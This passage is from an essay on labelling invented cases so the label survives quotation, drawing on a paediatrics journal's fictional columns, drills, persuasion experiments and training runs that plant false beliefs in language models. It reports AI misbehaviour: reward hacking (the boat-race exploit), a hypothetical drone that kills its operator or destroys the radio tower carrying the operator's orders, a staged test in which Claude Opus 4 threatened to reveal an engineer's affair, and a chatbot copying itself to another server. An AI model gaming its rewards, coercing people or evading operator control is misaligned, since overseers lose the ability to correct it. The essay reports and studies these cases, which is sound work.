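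That column, "Baby boy blue", appeared in 2010. It described a breastfed baby who showed signs of opioid exposure while his mother was taking a painkiller containing codeine. David Juurlink, a Toronto professor of medicine, had spent more than a decade investigating the claim that babies could receive a dangerous dose through breast milk. Andrew Gelman's blog post of the same title (2026) quotes Juurlink on why the column mattered. The only other such published cases were a 2006 report in *The Lancet* and two articles, since retracted, about the same baby, so the invented baby looked like a second, independent case. Doctors had no way to discover this mistake. PJ Media made a similar one when it counted one account of the drone story twice.

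The journal labelled the cases as fictional only in its instructions to authors. Instructions dated 2015 ask for "a fictional case", but those from 2010 do not mention fiction. The journal's description of the series would have misled readers. From 2001 until at least 2012, according to the Investigative Journalism Bureau's *‘Deeply troubling’*, the journal called the cases "short clinical examples" drawn from its surveys of paediatricians.

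Joan Robinson, the journal's editor-in-chief, told Retraction Watch that the cases were fictional to protect patients' confidentiality, and that nearly all of them were about well-known conditions, for which nobody would cite a single case. The second point has some merit, because an invented patient with a well-documented disease misleads doctors about the patient but not about the disease. Similarly, a made-up example of a program that cheats at a video game would do little damage, because there are plenty of real ones. The risk is much greater when an invented case is the main support for a disputed claim, such as that codeine in breast milk can poison a baby or that a drone will attack its operator.

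The Investigative Journalism Bureau counted at least 117 citations of the columns in peer-reviewed publications, and other academic work had cited those publications at least 2,194 times. Gizmodo reports 218 direct citations and describes them all as treating the cases "as fact", but a citation count can't show that. Some authors may have cited the columns only for their statistics, which came from real surveys. The bureau also goes too far when it claims in its headline that the fictional cases affected more than 2,000 studies. Most of these studies cite a paper that cites a column, and they may not use anything from the column itself.

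In *Separating fact from fiction* (2026), the Canadian Paediatric Society, which owns the journal, accepted that everyone who oversaw the columns had failed to tell readers that the cases were fictional. It apologised and added a linked "Society Note" to each column, so that the label would be attached wherever a database indexed the column. Medical Brief, a health news site, quotes Robinson's promise that future cases will be described as fictional in the text itself. That should work better than a link, which people can easily leave out when they copy a passage.

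By labelling all the columns at once, the journal may have marked real cases as fictional. Farah Abdulsatar of Western University told the bureau that the examples in her column were real, and that the journal had acted too quickly to have investigated. Several other contributors confirmed that theirs were made up. If Abdulsatar is right, doctors who trust the new note will dismiss real observations.

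Juurlink does not object to fictional teaching cases if the journal discloses that they are fictional when it publishes them. Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, dislikes them even when they are labeled, because people who make up a case can make it fit their story, while a real case is "constrained by reality". When a reader of the blog asked whether a label made such a case acceptable, Gelman conceded that it did for an individual case, but he still wanted medical journals to publish real cases and suggested putting the invented ones in a separate journal called *Medical Storytime*.

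Gelman's complaint also applies to AI writing. Colijn and Podar's noise-hunting weapon fails exactly as their explanation of reward hacking predicts, because they invented it to do so. A real failure would probably have been messier, and they might have learned something unexpected from it.

Another of Gelman's readers wondered why the journal had imitated case reports at all, when it could have written "a typical case would be that of a child" whose mother had taken certain drugs. This wording still tells a patient's story, but "would be" shows that the child is hypothetical, so it needs no separate label.

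### Drills and newsrooms

Organizers of military and emergency drills must send realistic false messages to staff whose job is to act on real ones. They commonly begin and end each message with the word "exercise", so that someone who misses it at the start may still hear it at the end.

This precaution failed in Hawaii on 13 January 2018, when an emergency officer sent a real missile alert to phones across the state. The US Federal Communications Commission found that the recorded drill message began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but included "This is not a drill" in between. The officer reported hearing that sentence but not the word "exercise". Most of the people in the room understood from the same recording that it was a drill, despite the contradiction.

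Journalists who re-enact real events face a problem closer to that of staged tests. The Society of Professional Journalists, an American organisation, tells them in its code to "clearly label illustrations and re-enactments". The Associated Press does not allow composite characters, which combine details from several real people. Every detail of a composite can be true even though the person never existed, so a fact-checker who confirms each detail may miss the problem. AI stories can become composites by accident. Geoffrey Hinton may have combined Apollo's test with Anthropic's in his account of a chatbot that copied itself to another server.

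### Talks and slides

The conventions differ in where the label goes, whether it stays with a copied passage and who has to answer for it.

| Convention | Where the label is | Does it stay with a copied passage? | Who is answerable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Scenario:" before an example | First word of the example | Only if the copy includes the beginning | The paper's authors |
| A "Story" heading and an explanatory sentence | Above the story | Only if the copy includes the sentence | The paper's authors |
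| An entry in the AI Incident Database | The record's category and title | No, the attached articles keep their own headlines | The database's editors |
| The OECD's "[AI generated]" | End of the summary | Only if the copy includes the end, and it does not show whether the event is real | Unclear |
| Paediatrics columns before 2026 | Instructions to authors, by 2015 | No | The journal and the society |
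| Paediatrics columns since the correction | A linked note, and in future the case itself | The note probably not, the wording in the case more often | The journal and the society |
| "Exercise" in a drill message | Both ends of the message | Usually, if the copy includes either end | The people running the drill |

Apart from the drill message, these conventions are for written text. Atherton and McGregor's rules apply only to one database, and the paediatricians' new rule only to one series of columns, so neither would have bound Hamilton at a conference in London. The journalists' code applies to reporters in the audience but not to the speaker.

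In a talk, the label can also get separated from the story, because the speaker may say "imagine" while the slide shows only the story, as with Stuart Russell's headline about the cooked cat. Putting the label on the slide too solves this problem, but whoever writes up the talk may still leave it out.

The speaker, who should know that the case is invented, therefore shares responsibility with the writer, who may not know. Full Fact quotes the Royal Aeronautical Society's correction, which places all the responsibility on the speaker, although Robinson and Bridgewater wrote the summary.

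The society put that notice on its own website, where people who had seen only a screenshot of the story would not see it. Willison put a correction inside the quotation on the blog, in square brackets after the word "UPDATE", so anyone who copies the whole quotation will copy the correction too. But the correction comes just above the line crediting the society's article, so some readers may think the society wrote it.

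## Whether labels work and how to write one that survives quotation

A correction inside a quotation, like the one on Willison's blog, stays with the text, but it helps only if readers take it into account. A label can be meant to stop people from believing that an event happened, or to stop the story from changing their opinions. A reader may know that the killer drone was imaginary and still become more afraid of military AI. Psychologists have mostly studied opinions and have found that labels do little to stop stories from changing them, though no known experiment has used an AI story.

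### Believing that it happened

Readers understand the usual labels. Appel and Maleckar, in *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, asked 135 students what they expected from news, fiction and "fake" stories (untrue ones meant to deceive). On a five-point scale, they rated the source's trustworthiness at 4.15 for news, 2.71 for fiction and 1.70 for fakes.

Readers also seem to separate a story's plot from its general claims. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024), a review of research on how stories absorb and persuade people, reports that readers mostly adopt claims that are not tied to the story's setting. Someone who watches a political drama may change their mind about a policy, but is unlikely to think that the fictional president holds office. This is less reassuring about the drone, because hardly anyone knows which simulations the Air Force has run, so most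 readers can't use what they already know to rule out the story as they can with a fictional president.

Experiments with deepfakes, realistic AI-made videos of things that never happened, come closer to measuring both effects of a label. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, participants in two experiments watched a deepfake of a witness making an accusation. A warning that the video was fake made it seem less reliable, but only partly reduced its effect on how guilty they thought the accused was. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants, using videos of someone appearing to confess to a crime or a moral lapse. The videos still influenced people who had seen a warning first. A label can therefore persuade people that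 a video is fake without cancelling its effect on their judgement.

### Changing opinions anyway

In their main experiment, Appel and Maleckar gave 186 British adults either a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a child at a shopping mall or one unrelated to crime and mental illness. Before reading the murder story, participants saw an introduction calling it non-fiction, fiction or fake, and then saw the label again in bold capitals. Afterwards everyone rated statements about how dangerous psychiatric patients are.

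| What participants read | Number of readers | Belief that patients are dangerous (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated story | 70 | 3.90 |
| Murder story labelled fake | 40 | 4.46 |
| Murder story labelled non-fiction | 36 | 4.79 |
| Murder story labelled fiction | 40 | 4.94 |

The story changed opinions under all three labels. It changed them about as much when labelled fiction as when labelled non-fiction, and the small difference could easily be chance. The fake label weakened the story's effect compared with the fiction label, but compared with the non-fiction label it made a clear difference only among people who enjoy thinking hard. With about 40 readers per group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the fiction label, but other researchers have found much the same. Appel and Maleckar describe an earlier experiment in which Melanie Green and Timothy Brock introduced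 the story as a dream, and this didn't change its effect on readers' beliefs either.

In *Fact versus fiction labeling*, Green, Garst and colleagues (2006) gave 392 students a speech labeled as either a real event or a dramatic creation. It was equally persuasive under both labels. The researchers also varied the quality of the arguments to test how closely students examined the speech, since attentive readers should find strong arguments more convincing than weak ones. When the topic did not seem to affect them personally, students who dislike effortful thinking examined the speech more closely if it was labeled as fact. Labeling a thought experiment "only a story" may therefore encourage some people to relax when they should be checking its premises.

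More specific warnings have not done much better. Green and Appel describe a study in which researchers told some participants that a story about a student dropping out of high school was not a typical case. The story still influenced their beliefs about why students drop out. In *Persistence of belief change in the face of deception* (Green and Donahue, 2011), participants read a story and only afterward learned that it was false, because of either deception by the author or an accident in publishing. They thought badly of the deceptive author but kept the beliefs they had taken from the story.

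A story's influence may even grow over time. In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, Appel and Richter (2007) had 58 people read a fictional story whose characters mention 16 general claims, half of them false, such as that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Compared with 23 people who read an unrelated story, those who read the false claims agreed less with the truth, by 0.34 points on a nine-point scale in a group tested immediately and by 0.61 in a group tested two weeks later. Appel and Richter suggest that people forget that the source was fiction sooner than they forget the claim, but acknowledge that they did not test this.

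The growth is less certain than the paper's title suggests. The difference between 0.34 and 0.61 is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The paper's significant result also depends on the true claims, which became slightly more persuasive over the same two weeks. Green and Appel cite a later meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, in which stories had a lasting advantage over other messages for attitudes and intentions but no significant one for beliefs. Appel and Richter's experiment is still good evidence that the influence did not fade within two weeks.

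### Labels that arrive late

Many people first see a label when it corrects a claim they have already heard. Psychologists call people's continued reliance on a retracted claim the continued influence effect. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a typical experiment, in which participants read a made-up news report about a waterworks that closed after fish died in the water. The report blames a company for dumping toxic chemicals, then withdraws the accusation. Participants still tend to agree that the company dumped the chemicals and should take responsibility.

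The remaining influence is small on average. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of only −0.05, barely statistically significant. Some retractions work completely. In the third experiment of *Did he or didn't he?*, a study of false claims about a person's character, readers who saw a retraction drew no worse conclusions than readers who had never seen the claim.

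Researchers disagree about how well corrections work against science misinformation. A meta-analysis of 75 studies by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín put the average benefit at 0.11 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) disputes that result, and Chan and Albarracín (2025) restated it in a reply. In these experiments, everyone who is supposed to see the correction does. But someone who saw only a screenshot of the drone story got no correction, which probably matters more than the small influence a story keeps after it is corrected.

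### Models trained on labelled falsehoods

Labelled stories also end up in the huge collections of text that developers use to train language models. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a label stops a model from learning a false claim. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 machine-written documents that treated one false claim as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible ones, such as a golfer turning down an offer in 2022, to obviously false ones about the law of gravity.

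Slocum and colleagues put a disclaimer at the top of every document, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts, and another labelled the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The disclaimers weakened the model's belief in the obviously false claims, but had little or no effect on its belief in the plausible ones. The model could recognise the documents as false when asked, so it had understood the disclaimer.

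One method did work. The researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents, with an instruction to pretend that the false claim was true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claim. They think the model learned to play a role and kept it separate from its normal answers. The same kind of instruction worked less well at the top of a document.

An invented drone test is more like the claim about the golfer than the one about the law of gravity, because it doesn't contradict anything a model has learned about the world. But 40,000 documents about one claim is an extreme number, and even without disclaimers the false beliefs usually took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to appear. The text below each disclaimer also presented the claim as fact. The experiment therefore suggests that a heading is a weak label for a model, but it doesn't show whether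 putting "would" and "imaginary" in every sentence would work better.

Other experiments show that models learn from invented material, but not that they take it for fact. In *FictionalQA* (2025), models became better at multiple-choice questions about made-up events after training on documents about them. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from learning specific facts and how much from familiarity with that kind of text. A model could also answer correctly while treating the events as fiction.

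Models can also become worse at telling what is real. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked models to classify 24 real names and 24 fictional ones, including Hogwarts and an invented substance called orrenite, as real or fictional. Models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell the two groups apart, while a model trained on thousands of facts kept most of it. Each document used to train that model followed a tag stating the document's fact, but the tag may not explain the difference, because the training also included true documents and ordinary instructions.

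These results cover models' statements, which may not match their behavior, as Jose and Stastny found with reward hacking. For a writer whose story may end up in training data, the statements are the main worry, because a model that repeats the drone story as fact adds another retelling.

### Rules for speakers and writers

A label should be in the sentence that people are most likely to quote. An opening "suppose" is lost when someone quotes only a later part of the story, and both human readers and models can absorb the text under a heading but miss the warning in the heading. The safest place for a label is next to the noun, as in "an imaginary drone". Words such as "simulation", "scenario" and "exercise" are poor labels because they can also describe a test that somebody actually ran.

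The verbs should stay conditional to the end, even if a page of "would" is tiresome, because this gives each sentence a second marker. If a marker has an 80 percent chance of surviving each retelling, it has about a 33 percent chance of surviving five. Adding a second marker that people drop independently raises the chance that at least one survives to 1 − (1 − 0.8⁵)², or about 55 percent. The real gain is probably smaller, because someone who rewrites a sentence as news may remove both at once.

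Speakers should avoid "we" and the names of real institutions in an invented case. Readers inferred whose drone it was from "We trained the system," and someone soon tweeted the story with "the Air Force" in place of "we." This advice is for human audiences, because when Slocum and colleagues replaced the fictional people and institutions in their training documents with real, well-known ones, it made no difference to what the model learned.

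Every slide and picture needs its own label, because people photograph slides without recording the speech. On a slide, the label needs to be in type as large as the story's. A real case beside an invented one needs a source and a date, such as "OpenAI, 2016" for the boat race, so that listeners can check it and see that the invented case has neither.

For a staged test, the sentence should state what the researchers made up and what the model did. For example, "In a test with a fictional company and a fictional engineer, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the engineer's affair." Calling the whole test "fictional" would wrongly suggest that the threat was made up too.

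Labels do not stop stories from changing opinions, so the teller must also be able to defend the general claim that listeners will take away. If the claim is that certain rewards would give a drone a reason to attack its operator, the teller should state those rewards and invite people to question them. This may also counter the relaxed reading that Green and colleagues found, though nobody seems to have tested the label "this is an argument".

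If a false version gets out, the correction belongs on the original page, in both the headline and the text. It should repeat the false claim and then say what happened. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, a retraction worked better when it reminded readers of the original claim, despite the fear that repeating a claim makes it more believable. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they are coherent and come from the source of the misinformation. A correction to the drone article could begin: "Colonel Hamilton says the drone that killed its operator was imaginary, and that the Air Force never ran the simulation this article described."

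### The drone passage, rewritten

The versions below are made up to show how a speaker could have told the drone story. They change one premise. In the published story the drone needs permission to fire, so killing the operator would not help it. Here it may fire unless the operator objects. In a talk, the passage could run:

> An imaginary drone would earn a point for every missile site it destroyed, and could fire unless its human operator said no. That imaginary drone would score more if it killed the operator. If its designers took off points for killing the operator, the imaginary drone could still gain by destroying the radio tower that carried the operator's orders. As far as I know, nobody has run this as a test. In 2016 OpenAI reported a real case in which a program playing a boat-racing game exploited its score by circling a lagoon for points instead of finishing the race.

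The slide needs only one sentence, with "Drawing of an imaginary drone" under any picture:

> An imaginary drone that scored only for destroyed targets could gain by killing its operator.

A conference reporter could summarise the talk like this:

> The colonel described an imaginary drone that would score more points if it killed the operator who could veto its strikes. The colonel argued that penalising attacks on the operator would not be enough, because the imaginary drone could destroy the operator's radio tower instead. The colonel knew of no test in which a drone had done either.

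The headline could be:

> Colonel uses imaginary drone to warn about badly chosen rewards

Every sentence about the drone still reads as a hypothetical or a denial when someone quotes it alone. If the second sentence of the summary instead began "Penalising that attack would not be enough", it would sound on its own as if an attack had happened.

A harder test is to cut each version to one sentence and then delete the word "imaginary" as well.

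| Version | What remains | What a reader might wrongly believe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talk | "That drone would score more if it killed the operator." | That the speaker means a particular drone |
| Slide | "A drone that scored only for destroyed targets could gain by killing its operator." | Probably nothing about a real event |
| Summary | "The colonel described a drone that would score more points if it killed the operator who could veto its strikes." | That the Air Force has a badly designed drone |
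| Headline | "Colonel uses drone to warn about badly chosen rewards" | That the colonel brought a drone |

The summary is the weakest of the four, because a colonel describing a drone usually means a real one. But none of the four reports a death or a test. "Imaginary drone kills operator" would be a livelier and equally accurate headline, but anyone who dropped the first word would repeat the story of June 2023.

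No wording stays accurate if a writer changes "could gain by killing" to "killed". Researchers could measure how often this happens by passing the old and new versions along chains of people and asking the last person in each chain whether the test took place. Moussaïd and colleagues passed information about triclosan along similar chains.

### Objections

Labelling a story as fiction did not significantly reduce how absorbed readers were in Appel and Maleckar's experiment. On a seven-point scale, average absorption was 4.41 when the story was labelled non-fiction, 4.28 when the same story was labelled fiction, and 3.85 when it was labelled "fake". "Imaginary" is therefore probably a better word than "fake" or "false", though the experiment did not test it. A labelled story may still get less press coverage. News outlets around the world are unlikely to have reported the colonel's drone story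 if it had been labelled imaginary, but the attention it received was largely due to the mistaken belief that it was real.

Audiences also skip labels. The label in that experiment was hard to miss, in bold capitals on a page before the story, so a footnote or a quick "hypothetically" would probably do less. A verb marker such as "would" is harder to skip, but a tired listener may still miss it. Saying that the story is imaginary both before and after telling it gives people who arrive late or stop paying attention a second chance to hear the label. The speaker then has to avoid adding "true story" as a joke, because one contradictory sentence can undermine both labels, as it did in the Hawaii missile alert.

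A more serious worry is that heavy marking will make real cases sound doubtful. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of experiments, cites research in which deepfakes made people trust news less, but those videos were deceptive, and an honest label may have a different effect. The Canadian paediatrics journal is a closer example, because its blanket notice may have marked at least one real case as fictional.

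Marking real cases as clearly as invented ones should reduce this problem. Sutradhar and Roger took a similar precaution with their model, adding documents with true facts so that the tag would not become a sign that the text after it was false. Labeling only the invented cases is also risky, because the audience may assume that every unlabeled case happened, including an invented one the speaker forgot to label.
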